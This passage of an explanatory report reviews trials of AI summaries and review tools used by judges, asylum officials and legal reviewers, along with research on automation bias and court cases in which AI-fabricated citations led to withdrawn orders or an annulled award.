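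Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, gives his finished judgments to Copilot and asks it to identify internal inconsistencies, according to a newsletter also called *Judging AI*. He can quickly decide whether each suggestion is right because he wrote the text, and he doesn't always agree with Copilot. The example shows how quickly someone who already knows the material can check AI output, although the output here isn't a summary.

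Negative answers are harder to check because there is no page to look up. If the answer is that no witness mentioned a wait of more than 40 minutes, confirming it by reading the transcript would take 100 hours at 50 pages an hour. A summary contains many implied negatives, because readers tend to assume that anything it doesn't mention is unimportant or not in the record.

A summary can also help a judge who reads everything anyway. In *VP Evans*, Judge McNall said he was satisfied with the AI summaries. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright takes this to mean that he had read the documents independently, although he didn't say so in those words. If the firm is right, the summaries didn't save him any reading, but they could still have spared him some writing.

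A judge in that position spends the same time reading with or without a summary, so the summary saves time only if it makes the rest of her work faster. Suppose she has to find 40 passages again while writing her decision. If a summary with links cuts each search from five minutes to two, she saves two hours, minus the half-hour she spent on prompting and any time spent correcting the summary.

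## What have trials measured about speed and accuracy?

Few of the figures a court would need for such a calculation come from experiments. Researchers have timed law students, asylum officials and benefits staff working with AI, and one team has run a nationwide trial with serving judges. No published trial appears to have both timed judges checking AI summaries against the source record and counted the errors they missed. The existing trials mostly measured how much faster people worked with software, and only one looked closely at what people did when the software was wrong.

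### Law students and one-sentence summaries

The experiment that most directly compared summaries with another kind of help took place in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read the same three complaints (documents that start a lawsuit and set out the plaintiff's claims) and answered questions about them. Many questions asked for details, such as the state in which a company had an address for receiving legal papers. The last two questions about each complaint asked whether the plaintiff should win, and why.

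The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups: no AI help, an AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the text, or both the summary and the highlighting. The students had no time limit, and the complaint stayed on the screen while they answered. Each summary was a single sentence. One covered only the defendant's use of false and misleading information to try to collect a debt. The same software produced the highlighting by shading each word according to how much it had influenced the summary.

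Students without AI took an average of 1,338 seconds (just over 22 minutes) to finish all three complaints. Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, 30 per cent less. Those with summaries alone were no faster than those without AI. Students with both were faster than those with neither but seemed slower than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for that last difference is weak.

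The quicker students did not get more questions wrong. Average accuracy was between 85 and 88 per cent in all four groups. The test could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, about seven percentage points here, but it could have missed a smaller drop in accuracy. The AI help also made no measurable difference to what students thought of each case, how much they wrote about it or whether they scrolled to the end.

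Nielsen and colleagues could not establish why the highlighting worked. Students did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, and the highlighting did not seem to make them overconfident. The researchers think students kept looking until they found the right passage, which they could easily recognise, so better help shortened the search without changing the answer. The summaries probably failed because one general sentence leaves out details such as a company's address. The researchers think summaries might be more useful than highlighting for other tasks, such as finding relevant precedents.

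The experiment provides little evidence about checking, because the students had no faulty summaries to find. Two lawyers had rated summaries of 100 randomly selected complaints, and the researchers used only summaries that both lawyers considered ready to publish. The lawyers agreed on 58 of the 100, and neither would have published nine of them.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test of the same software, in which Norkute and colleagues (2021) timed two legally trained employees reviewing one-sentence summaries for correctness and style. Highlighting cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. The test had only two participants and did not score the quality of their work, so it is weak evidence that checks can be faster. Because the highlighting marks the words that shaped the summary, it may not lead a checker to a fact that the summary left out.

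The software in these tests is now old. Current models write summaries of several pages and can link each statement to the record, so the finding that summaries bring no gain may not apply to them. Later trials have been more favourable to AI in general. In a 2024 trial, 59 law students with access to GPT-4 completed drafting assignments much faster, with little or no change in quality. But that trial tested drafting, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between summaries and highlighting with a recent model.

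### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A 2026 trial found that AI can make legal reviewers more accurate as well as faster. It concerned default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued never responds. In Los Angeles, many of these cases come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases there, so often only the court can notice that a claim is too late or too high. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a Stanford team designed with the court's judges and lawyers.

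The court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Its research attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements in each case. An average file has about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. The researchers did not time individual reviews. They estimated the four minutes from the weekly number of requests and the hours set aside for them.

To see how well such quick reviews work, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three law students reviewed each case separately, spending about 14 minutes on each review, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The researchers found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases, for example because the debt was too old or essential evidence was missing. In 10 per cent it should have reduced the amount, and in 32 per cent the debt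 buyer should have corrected its papers first. Quick human review was therefore missing serious mistakes before anyone introduced AI.

The tool answers a fixed list of questions about each case, in five steps:

1. Software converts the scanned filings into text and stores them page by page.
2. For each question, a search program picks the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables needed to answer the question.
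4. A conventional program looks for each quotation in the filings. If it finds a match, it replaces the model's version with the exact words from the file. If it finds none, it discards the quotation.
5. The model writes a recommendation, either "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations.

The reviewer sees the quotations next to the recommendation and can open the original page. For example, if the question is whether the debt buyer gave the date of the last payment, the tool might show the sentence from the complaint that gives it as 4 December 2022. The fourth step keeps out invented quotations, but it can't stop the model from misreading a real one or recover a page that the search missed. The search rarely missed pages during the tool's development.

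In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training that the researchers had designed with one of the court's specialists. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases for up to 10 minutes each. If time ran out, the website recorded any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

Students with the tool judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9 per cent) less per requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case across the trial's seven requirements. The gains varied considerably between requirements.

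| What the student had to verify | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt since then | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
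| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested is no more than the complaint asked for | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, as are all the time savings except those for ownership of the debt and proof of agreement. The tool saved the most time where students would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact. Proof of agreement is usually in one place, so students had little searching to do, and working out who owned the debt takes reasoning even once they have found the right page. Similarly, the line of testimony on curbside voting discussed earlier is much quicker to confirm than to find.

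Much of the improvement in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer good claims. Approving a bad claim is the worse mistake for an absent defendant, but the evidence on that mistake is limited. The sample included 11 reviews of cases with defects serious enough to end the claim. Students rejected eight of them without the tool and nine with it. With the tool, students also caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 without it, but the researchers caution that this difference comes from only one or two cases. Students were slightly worse at noticing defects in the debtor's address with the tool, finding 12 of 19, compared with 13 without it.

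Worledge and colleagues also found that students caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations. However, across the requirements, they accepted some in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly. The tool still improved overall accuracy because students gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

Students using the tool did not always accept its answers. On six of the seven requirements, they were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone, although these differences are too small to be sure of. On the remaining requirement, whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the tool alone was right 93 per cent of the time and students using it were right 91 per cent of the time, so human review made the result slightly worse.

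The time saving may not carry over to the court. Based on the average times per requirement, students spent about five and three-quarter minutes on a case without the tool and four and a quarter with it. Court staff are estimated to have four minutes per case, so the students were a little slower even with AI. Staff who already work at that pace might not get any faster, but they might make fewer mistakes in the same four minutes.

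That benefit could be larger at the court than in the trial. The students had a checklist and up to 10 minutes, which probably helped those without AI do better than the court does in practice. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had refused none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have ended the claim. But court staff have far more experience than the students and may use the tool differently. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

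The result also can't be applied directly to summaries. The tool gives recommendations on fixed questions, so the reviewer knows in advance what a complete answer has to cover. If the tool finds no sworn declaration, it marks that requirement as not satisfied, and the reviewer can see the gap. A summary of a witness's testimony has no fixed questions to check it against. However, the tool could still leave out a letter that mattered for a reason its questions don't cover.

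### Twenty-three minutes per asylum case

The British Home Office has published a figure for the time saved by AI summaries, though asylum officials used them, not judges. Its tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool uses a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Officials logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without. On average, officials who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster, which implies a review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72.

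The officials reported the times themselves, and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available. The evaluation does not describe random assignment, so the officials who used the tool may have been faster readers or had easier cases. It also gives no range for the 23 minutes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The 23-minute saving seems to leave out a large part of the checking. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before officials received any, and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or incomplete. The saving is based on officials' own time on transcripts. The Home Office describes the specialists' work separately and does not say how long it took.

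By a rough calculation, 91 out of every 100 summaries reached an official and saved 23 minutes each, or about 35 hours in total. The specialists had to check all 100, so checks averaging 21 minutes would have used up the whole saving. Re-reading a 50-page transcript in full takes about an hour at the pace assumed in the 500-page example, so the pilot used more time than it saved if the specialists did this for every summary. If they used a quicker check, they could have missed errors, and the 9 per cent figure may be too low.

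Some evidence suggests that errors got past them. According to Byline Times (2025), which cites the news site Context, half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. In the Home Office's own survey after the first pilot, 23 per cent of users, or about six of the 26 officials who responded, were not fully confident in the summaries. The department set aside the survey from the second pilot because only six people replied.

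Without the specialists, officials would also have received the faulty summaries and had to find the mistakes themselves. The pilot did not measure how long that would take or how often they would succeed. The Home Office could argue that the specialists were a precaution for the pilot and shouldn't count as a running cost, but the officials' checking time would then have to be counted instead.

The summaries did not link to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said in interviews that the lack of links was why they saved little time. An official who doubts a date in a summary has to search the whole transcript for it. Others said the summary was a useful reminder of a case. That is a more modest use than replacing the transcript, and it needs less checking if the official has already read the transcript.

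The evaluation found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Reviewers examined a sample of decisions and upheld similar proportions of those made with and without AI, but the report does not give the sample size or the proportions. Officials interviewed also said the summaries had not influenced them, although people cannot always tell what has influenced their judgment.

In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said the tool had become operational on 27 April 2026. He added that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, which limits how much time a summary can save them. In another Home Office answer a week before that one, he had responded to a question about the error rates of asylum tools with the figures from the 2024 pilot.

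Open Rights Group objects that no research shows that language models improve productivity in this work, and that having people verify the output often adds to the workload. The first claim is slightly overstated, because a self-reported saving with a comparison group is still evidence, though weak. The second is a reasonable concern that the Home Office could have settled by publishing how long its specialists took.

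### A popular tool that saved four seconds

A trial in Colorado shows why users' impressions are a poor substitute for timing. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool for the state officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions, and the official edits them. The tool does not write summaries, but the official has to compare a machine's draft with the file, as she would when checking a summary.

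Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The researchers randomly decided whether each official started with or without the tool. The software recorded the drafting time, so nobody had to estimate it. Staff from the agency's quality team then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

Officials finished an average of four seconds sooner with the tool, which is no real difference. The quality team did not clearly prefer the questions written with AI. The tool sped up some easy claims, but on harder ones officials spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it.

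Yet all eight officials called the tool very or somewhat useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Half believed it had saved them time. If the agency had relied on a satisfaction survey, it would probably have judged the pilot a success.

Comparing the new work with old files could also have misled the agency. The quality team preferred questions written by the model alone to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 54 per cent to 31. But it also preferred questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. These officials may have been better than average, or they may have done better work because they had no backlog or knew that researchers were watching. A court that tests a summarising tool for six months and compares the results with the previous year could make the same mistake.

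The trial was small, and the agency did not choose the eight officials at random. The tool used a small model that could run on the agency's own secure system, and a more powerful model's output might have needed less editing. Even so, the trial is the clearest measurement so far of correction work cancelling out the time a machine saves.

### Trials with serving judges

The first field experiments on AI and judges' decisions tested numerical risk scores, not text. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the first such randomised trial tested whether risk assessments changed what judges decided. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, and the scores were meant to inform decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Nielsen and colleagues report early results showing that the scores had little effect on the judges.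 A judge can't compare a score with the record line by line, as she can with a summary.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial in Pakistan of JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. The researchers built JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course.

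Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where more judges had received the chatbot and the specific training with districts where fewer had. Courts in a district with a typical share of these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than the researchers would expect with none, an increase of 6.3 per cent over the average. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments the same judge wrote before and after the trial, and found a small improvement in quality. The model agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

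Counting resolved cases has an advantage over timing a single task, because the count reflects all of a judge's work, including time spent checking the chatbot's answers. If checking took longer than the tool saved, the count would tend to fall. But a judge who skipped the checks would also resolve more cases, and the figures don't show whether a judge did them. The fall in appeals is only partly reassuring, because the parties may never discover an omission.

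The trial also can't show how much summaries contributed. According to the chat records, judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing. The specific training shifted their use from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify, towards improving text and summarising. It also taught them to compare the output with its sources. Mehmood and colleagues did not time those comparisons or count the errors in the summaries. They also developed the tool they were testing, although they registered their analysis plan in advance.

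One field study improved judges' work without AI. In *Judging the Judges*, Caplin, Gomberg and Sadka studied Mexican labour courts where judges were making mistakes because they were short of time. They indexed the pages of randomly chosen case files so that judges could quickly find the information they needed, and changed nothing else. Successful appeals fell sharply, and by half in complex cases.

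The Mexican result fits well with the trials of law students. An index, highlighting and verified quotations, which all help a reader find the right place in the source record, brought measurable gains. The one-sentence summaries, which did not point to any passage, brought none, and some asylum officials said they saved little time because references were missing. This suggests that a summary's links to the record may matter more than its prose, although no trial has compared the same summary with and without links.

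### The review window

None of these researchers gave checkers the same AI output and different amounts of time to check it. Nielsen and colleagues set no time limit. Worledge and colleagues gave everyone 10 minutes. The Home Office and the Colorado team let officials work at their own pace, and the Pakistani judges had their normal caseloads. A court therefore can't tell from these trials whether giving a judge an hour instead of 20 minutes to check a summary would prevent many errors.

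Two of the teams predicted the effects of a tighter time limit. Nielsen and colleagues expect that students with highlighting would then be more accurate than students without it, who could no longer take as long as they needed. They mention a pilot under time pressure in which the groups still differed in speed, but do not report its results in detail. Worledge and colleagues likewise think that a limit shorter than 10 minutes could prevent students without AI from reviewing a case thoroughly, which would increase the tool's advantage in finding defects. The difference in speed could shrink, and it would disappear if both groups used all the time available.

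Both predictions assume that the AI is usually right. When it is wrong, having little time could have the opposite effect. A student with 10 minutes might open the cited page and find that the tool has misread a date, while a student with three might just accept the recommendation. The existing data can't settle this, since students may have spent longer on some cases because they were difficult. Comparing fast and slow reviews would therefore not show what extra time does for the same person on the same file.

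A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give judges a 100-page transcript and a summary containing one fabrication, one distortion and one omission, and randomly assign them 15 minutes, an hour or three hours to check it. Another group could write their own summaries without AI. Some judges should receive a summary without planted errors, so that researchers could count false alarms. The results would show how the chance of finding each kind of error rises with time, which Lijo had to assume. They would also show whether judges with three hours find the omission or just spend longer on the passages the summary cites.

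## Which errors does a hurried check miss, and what happens when one gets through?

A hurried check is most likely to miss omissions, followed by distortions that come with a real citation. It should catch most fabrications, because the checker only has to search for the source and not find it. Yet the best-known cases about AI errors in rulings involve fabrications, mainly because those are the errors an opponent can prove.

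### Why people miss errors

To find an omission, a checker has to notice that something is absent, and people are bad at this even with familiar subjects. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems", meaning anything not shown in the diagram. Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have attributed about 47 per cent of failures to "all other problems" to account for the missing causes, but they attributed only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A judge may likewise assume that the topics in a summary are the only ones in the case.

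Having the full record within reach doesn't help much if a machine usually points out what matters. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch reliable gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events but occasionally missed one. The gauges showed the events to both groups, but students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't flag, while students without it missed about 3 per cent.

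In *Artificial Intelligence In The Hearing Room* (2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say they think parties to an arbitration should most fear that a tribunal will have AI summarise a large file and lose "a nuance, a footnote, or the best point in a losing party's argument". This is their opinion, and they don't report any cases in which it has happened.

A checker who confirms only that the cited page covers the right subject can miss a distortion of what it says. Specialists publish such distortions too. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled studies that compared statements in medical journals with the articles they cited. About 25 per cent of the statements did not match their source, and about 12 per cent contained a serious error. The specialists who wrote and edited those articles had far more time to check them than a judge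 with a hearing the next morning.

Anchoring affects how a checker reads the record. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice, loaded to total three or nine, before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled nine about eight. A summary might influence a checker more than dice would, because it is meant to describe the case, but the experiment tested numbers and not accounts of evidence.

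Expectations can also change how experts see evidence. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched years earlier. The researchers told them, falsely, that the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Three examiners said that their prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide. The sample was tiny, but the examiners were looking at the same prints as before. A judge who has already read that Mr Doyle was standing beside the door might similarly take "I took him to be Mr Doyle" as confirmation.

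Automation bias becomes harder to resist as a tool improves, because the checker gets used to finding nothing wrong. Airport baggage screeners face a similar problem, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. People missed the target object 7 per cent of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it appeared in 1 per cent of them.

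A better tool can still leave fewer errors overall. On those figures, people would miss 3.5 targets in every 100 images at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower. But each remaining error is about four times as likely to get past the checker, so a court that buys a more accurate tool can't assume its checks will catch the same proportion of errors as before.

Expertise gives some protection against accepting AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced chose the right category for 82 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. If legal work is similar, a new clerk is a riskier checker than the judge, though the clerk is more likely to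 have the time.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, tracked the eye movements of people who didn't have time to read a whole text. These readers spent more time on the early pages and the beginnings of paragraphs, and skipped ahead when they stopped learning much from a passage. A witness usually answers her own side's questions before cross-examination, so someone who skims a transcript this way may pay least attention to the part where she made concessions.

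A checker may also take the easier option of reading the summary closely and hardly opening the transcript. She can correct an awkward sentence or notice that two dates conflict, and feel that she has done a fair amount of checking, but the wording of a summary is little evidence of whether it is faithful to the transcript. The idea that deadlines shift judges' attention from the record to the prose is an inference from how people skim, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

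### How often the errors occur

Published error rates go out of date quickly. The rate of more than 17 per cent given earlier for legal research tools comes from 2024 tests of products that have since changed. In the October 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report*, from the testing company Vals AI, three legal research products and ChatGPT each scored about 80 per cent for accuracy on about 200 questions, while lawyers scored 71 per cent. The February 2025 edition covered document summaries, on which the best product scored 77 per cent and lawyers scored 50 per cent.

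Those scores suggest that summaries written by people are also far from perfect, but they don't show how many summaries contained an error that mattered, because a summary can lose marks for being vague or leaving out a minor point. The tests also used documents much shorter than a trial record, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

Most figures also combine errors that need different checks. For example, the Home Office removed 9 per cent of pilot asylum summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, but gave no separate figures for the two.

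The clearest count that separates unsupported statements from omissions comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared AI-written notes of consultations with the full transcripts. Of nearly 13,000 sentences in the notes, 1.47 per cent were not properly supported by the transcripts. These included some distortions as well as fabrications. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45 per cent should have been reflected in the notes but were left out.

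The clinicians considered 44 per cent of the unsupported statements serious, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the serious ones outnumbered the serious unsupported statements by 286 to 84. Someone who only looked up what the notes said could have found at most 84 of these serious errors. The notes came from several versions of the researchers' system, including some poor ones, so the totals reflect a system still in development. The ratio between those totals is more relevant to courts than the rates, although testimony could easily produce a different one.

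Small errors can also accumulate. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lawyers describe AI that gives too little weight to one kind of risk when it reviews documents. This skews the case strategy, which shapes the submissions, yet no single step looks wrong. Errors could accumulate in the same way when the immigration tribunal uses Copilot for bundle summaries, issue lists and decision templates.

### The two withdrawn orders

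In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers found serious errors in them. The errors arose in research and drafting, and the judges said the usual check never took place. Neither case involved a checker missing a mistake in an AI summary of evidence.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case that the Jackson Federation of Teachers and others had brought against state officials. The order misquoted state law and referred to allegations, parties and declarations (sworn written statements) that did not exist, according to the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. The defendants asked him to clarify or correct the order, and he replaced it on 23 July.

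Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket, the court's file for the case. Synthesising a docket is close to summarising it, so this case is more relevant here than a false citation in a legal argument would be. Anyone who looked for the invented declarations on the docket would have seen that they were not there.

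Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. He wrote in his letter that this one was an early draft that had skipped this review and "should have never been docketed". He blamed a lapse in human oversight but did not explain who docketed the draft or how.

The other order came from Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, who on 30 June refused to dismiss a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). The opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained invented quotations, some attributed to the defendants. Lawyers in the case found the errors. Neals's chambers already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but only by word of mouth. Reuters' *Two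 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that this order had also not gone through the usual review.

Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham University, was not fully convinced by these explanations. He asked Bloomberg Law whether it was an incredible coincidence that, on the rare occasion when two judges released drafts by accident, both drafts misused AI. If judges release unreviewed drafts more often than anyone realises, AI has exposed an existing gap, because invented quotations are easier to spot than a clerk's weak reasoning. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Charles Grassley, whose questions led to the letters, described the orders as approved by the judges. That is hard to reconcile with Wingate's account of a draft that went out by mistake.

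Both judges then tightened their procedures. A second clerk now reviews every draft in Wingate's chambers before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and adopted a multi-level review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printed cases should stop invented authorities, and a clerk who reads them may also catch a distorted holding. The clerk would miss a declaration that the draft left out unless she also read the docket, and Wingate doesn't say in his letter whether she does.

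The errors came to light quickly because the orders were public and the opposing lawyers knew the case. A summary that only the judge reads gets no such scrutiny, and official statistics don't make up for that. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it did not systematically track, nationally, cases where judges had acted on suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings. Its letter also gives no count of errors in judges' own work.

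### Did the judge decide the case?

If an AI error affects a ruling, the losing party will usually want a court to set the ruling aside. A useful British precedent is *Medpro v HMRC* (2025), an Upper Tribunal case about a judge who copied from lawyers. A healthcare company and its director had wanted to appeal late against tax penalties of more than £1 million. The First-tier Tribunal refused, in a decision of 122 paragraphs. Nearly all of the first 109 came from the two sides' written arguments, without acknowledgement.

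The taxpayers' lawyers noticed the copying only shortly before the appeal hearing, more than a year and a half after the decision. They and HMRC then agreed on a marked-up copy that showed what the judge had taken from whom. They could do this because they had the original documents and the judge had reproduced the wording. A language model normally rewords its source, so a similar comparison might show nothing even if a judge had relied on an AI summary throughout.

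Much of the copied text was undisputed background. In the rest, the Upper Tribunal found that the decision recorded the submissions of whichever side won each point, HMRC or the taxpayers, and left out the losing side's arguments. The decision also contained little about the oral evidence, which the lawyers could not have anticipated when they wrote their arguments before the hearing. An AI summary of those written arguments would also have lacked the oral evidence.

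The copying introduced an error. HMRC had quoted an Upper Tribunal decision in an earlier case and identified it in a footnote. The judge removed the footnotes, which left the quotation attributed to the Court of Appeal, a higher court.

None of this automatically invalidated the decision. In an earlier case, *IG Markets v Crinion*, the Court of Appeal had upheld a judgment that took almost all its words from one side's closing submissions, although it called the copying "thoroughly bad practice". The Upper Tribunal said judges may use tools and technology, including cutting and pasting, as long as a fair reading of the decision makes clear that they brought "their own independent judgment to bear".

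The taxpayers won because the judge's reasons were inadequate. The decision mentioned that the director had been seriously ill during much of the period, but the Upper Tribunal could not tell how much weight, if any, the judge had given the illness or whether the judge had balanced it against the delay. The Upper Tribunal took into account how busy the lower tribunal was and that the judge had released the decision only ten days after the hearing, but it still sent the case back for a new decision.

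HMRC appealed on a separate question, whether the Upper Tribunal can issue guidance on late appeals (Court of Appeal, *HMRC v Medpro*, 2026), so the finding on reasons went unchallenged. The taxpayers have since applied to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

*Medpro* is useful for AI summaries because nobody has to prove which tool a judge used. If the decision doesn't explain why an important argument failed, the losing party can appeal, whether the judge forgot the argument, never read it or relied on a summary that left it out. But a decision can read well and deal with every issue in the summary even if the summary left one out. Judge McNall's statement in *VP Evans* that he had weighed the arguments himself is helpful evidence of independent judgment, but he could have said it sincerely even if one of the arguments had never reached him.

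### An award with invented authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec went further than *Medpro* and concluded that the arbitrator had handed over part of his role. Osman, a care provider, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period before its first resident arrived. Its agreement with the health authority gave it 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

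Osman and its association argued that the arbitrator had got the law on time limits wrong. The argument failed because a Quebec court can't annul an award just for a legal error. Justice Martin Sheehan also noted that the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement, so the arbitrator's result was at least defensible.

The other argument was that he had not followed the arbitration procedure, because the parties had chosen him to decide and he had left part of the work to AI. The evidence was in his footnotes, which quoted an article nobody could find and cited three court decisions that did not exist. The reference numbers for those decisions led to unrelated cases. The publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that an arbitration award he had relied on did not exist either.

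The arbitrator had cited that award to show that another tribunal had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract. A real decision with a similar number involved a 30-day limit, but the limit came from Quebec's Labour Code, not a contract. A hurried checker who found the real case, saw "30 days" and stopped there could have thought the citation was just badly formatted.

The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that a civil court needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Since every legal source the arbitrator relied on in his own reasoning was false, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role in reviewing the result. The judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

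The evidence showed that nobody had looked up the authorities, but it is less clear whether it showed who wrote the reasoning. An arbitrator could decide a case himself, write his own reasons and then ask a chatbot for citations, and the footnotes would look the same. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article goes beyond the judgment when it says that AI drafted all of the award's reasoning. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* is more careful, noting that AI use was not itself the ground for annulment.

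Sheehan accepted that lawyers increasingly use language models to summarise documents, and saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool. He said that an award with some false references or minor AI use might stand. A court would have to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award. In this case the false authorities were central, and a party could reasonably believe that proper research would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

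The award cited other cases only where it summarised the parties' positions, and the court did not examine whether those summaries were accurate. If the arbitrator had used AI only for those summaries, and Osman's best argument had been left out, no false reference would have exposed the omission. Osman would have had to notice it and persuade the court that it mattered.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the decision applies. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reads it as guidance for judges as well as arbitrators. But the decision comes from a court of first instance and does not bind courts outside Quebec. Sheehan himself said that an ordinary appeal might end differently. An appeal court could uphold a correct judgment despite a flaw in how the judge produced it.

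### Could a party prove that nobody checked?

A party who suspects that a judge used an unchecked summary may not know whether there was a summary at all, since judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged to describe their preparation. Even if she knows there was one, the judge's failure to mention a piece of evidence does not show that he missed it, because judges don't have to discuss every argument or fact.

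Litigants who ask a judge how errors got into an order may not get a full answer. When the parties in the Mississippi case asked Wingate, he attributed the mistakes only to "clerical errors", according to the ABA Journal. He gave the full explanation three months after the order, when the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to him. In arbitration, the duty to keep deliberations confidential could also make an arbitrator reluctant to answer.

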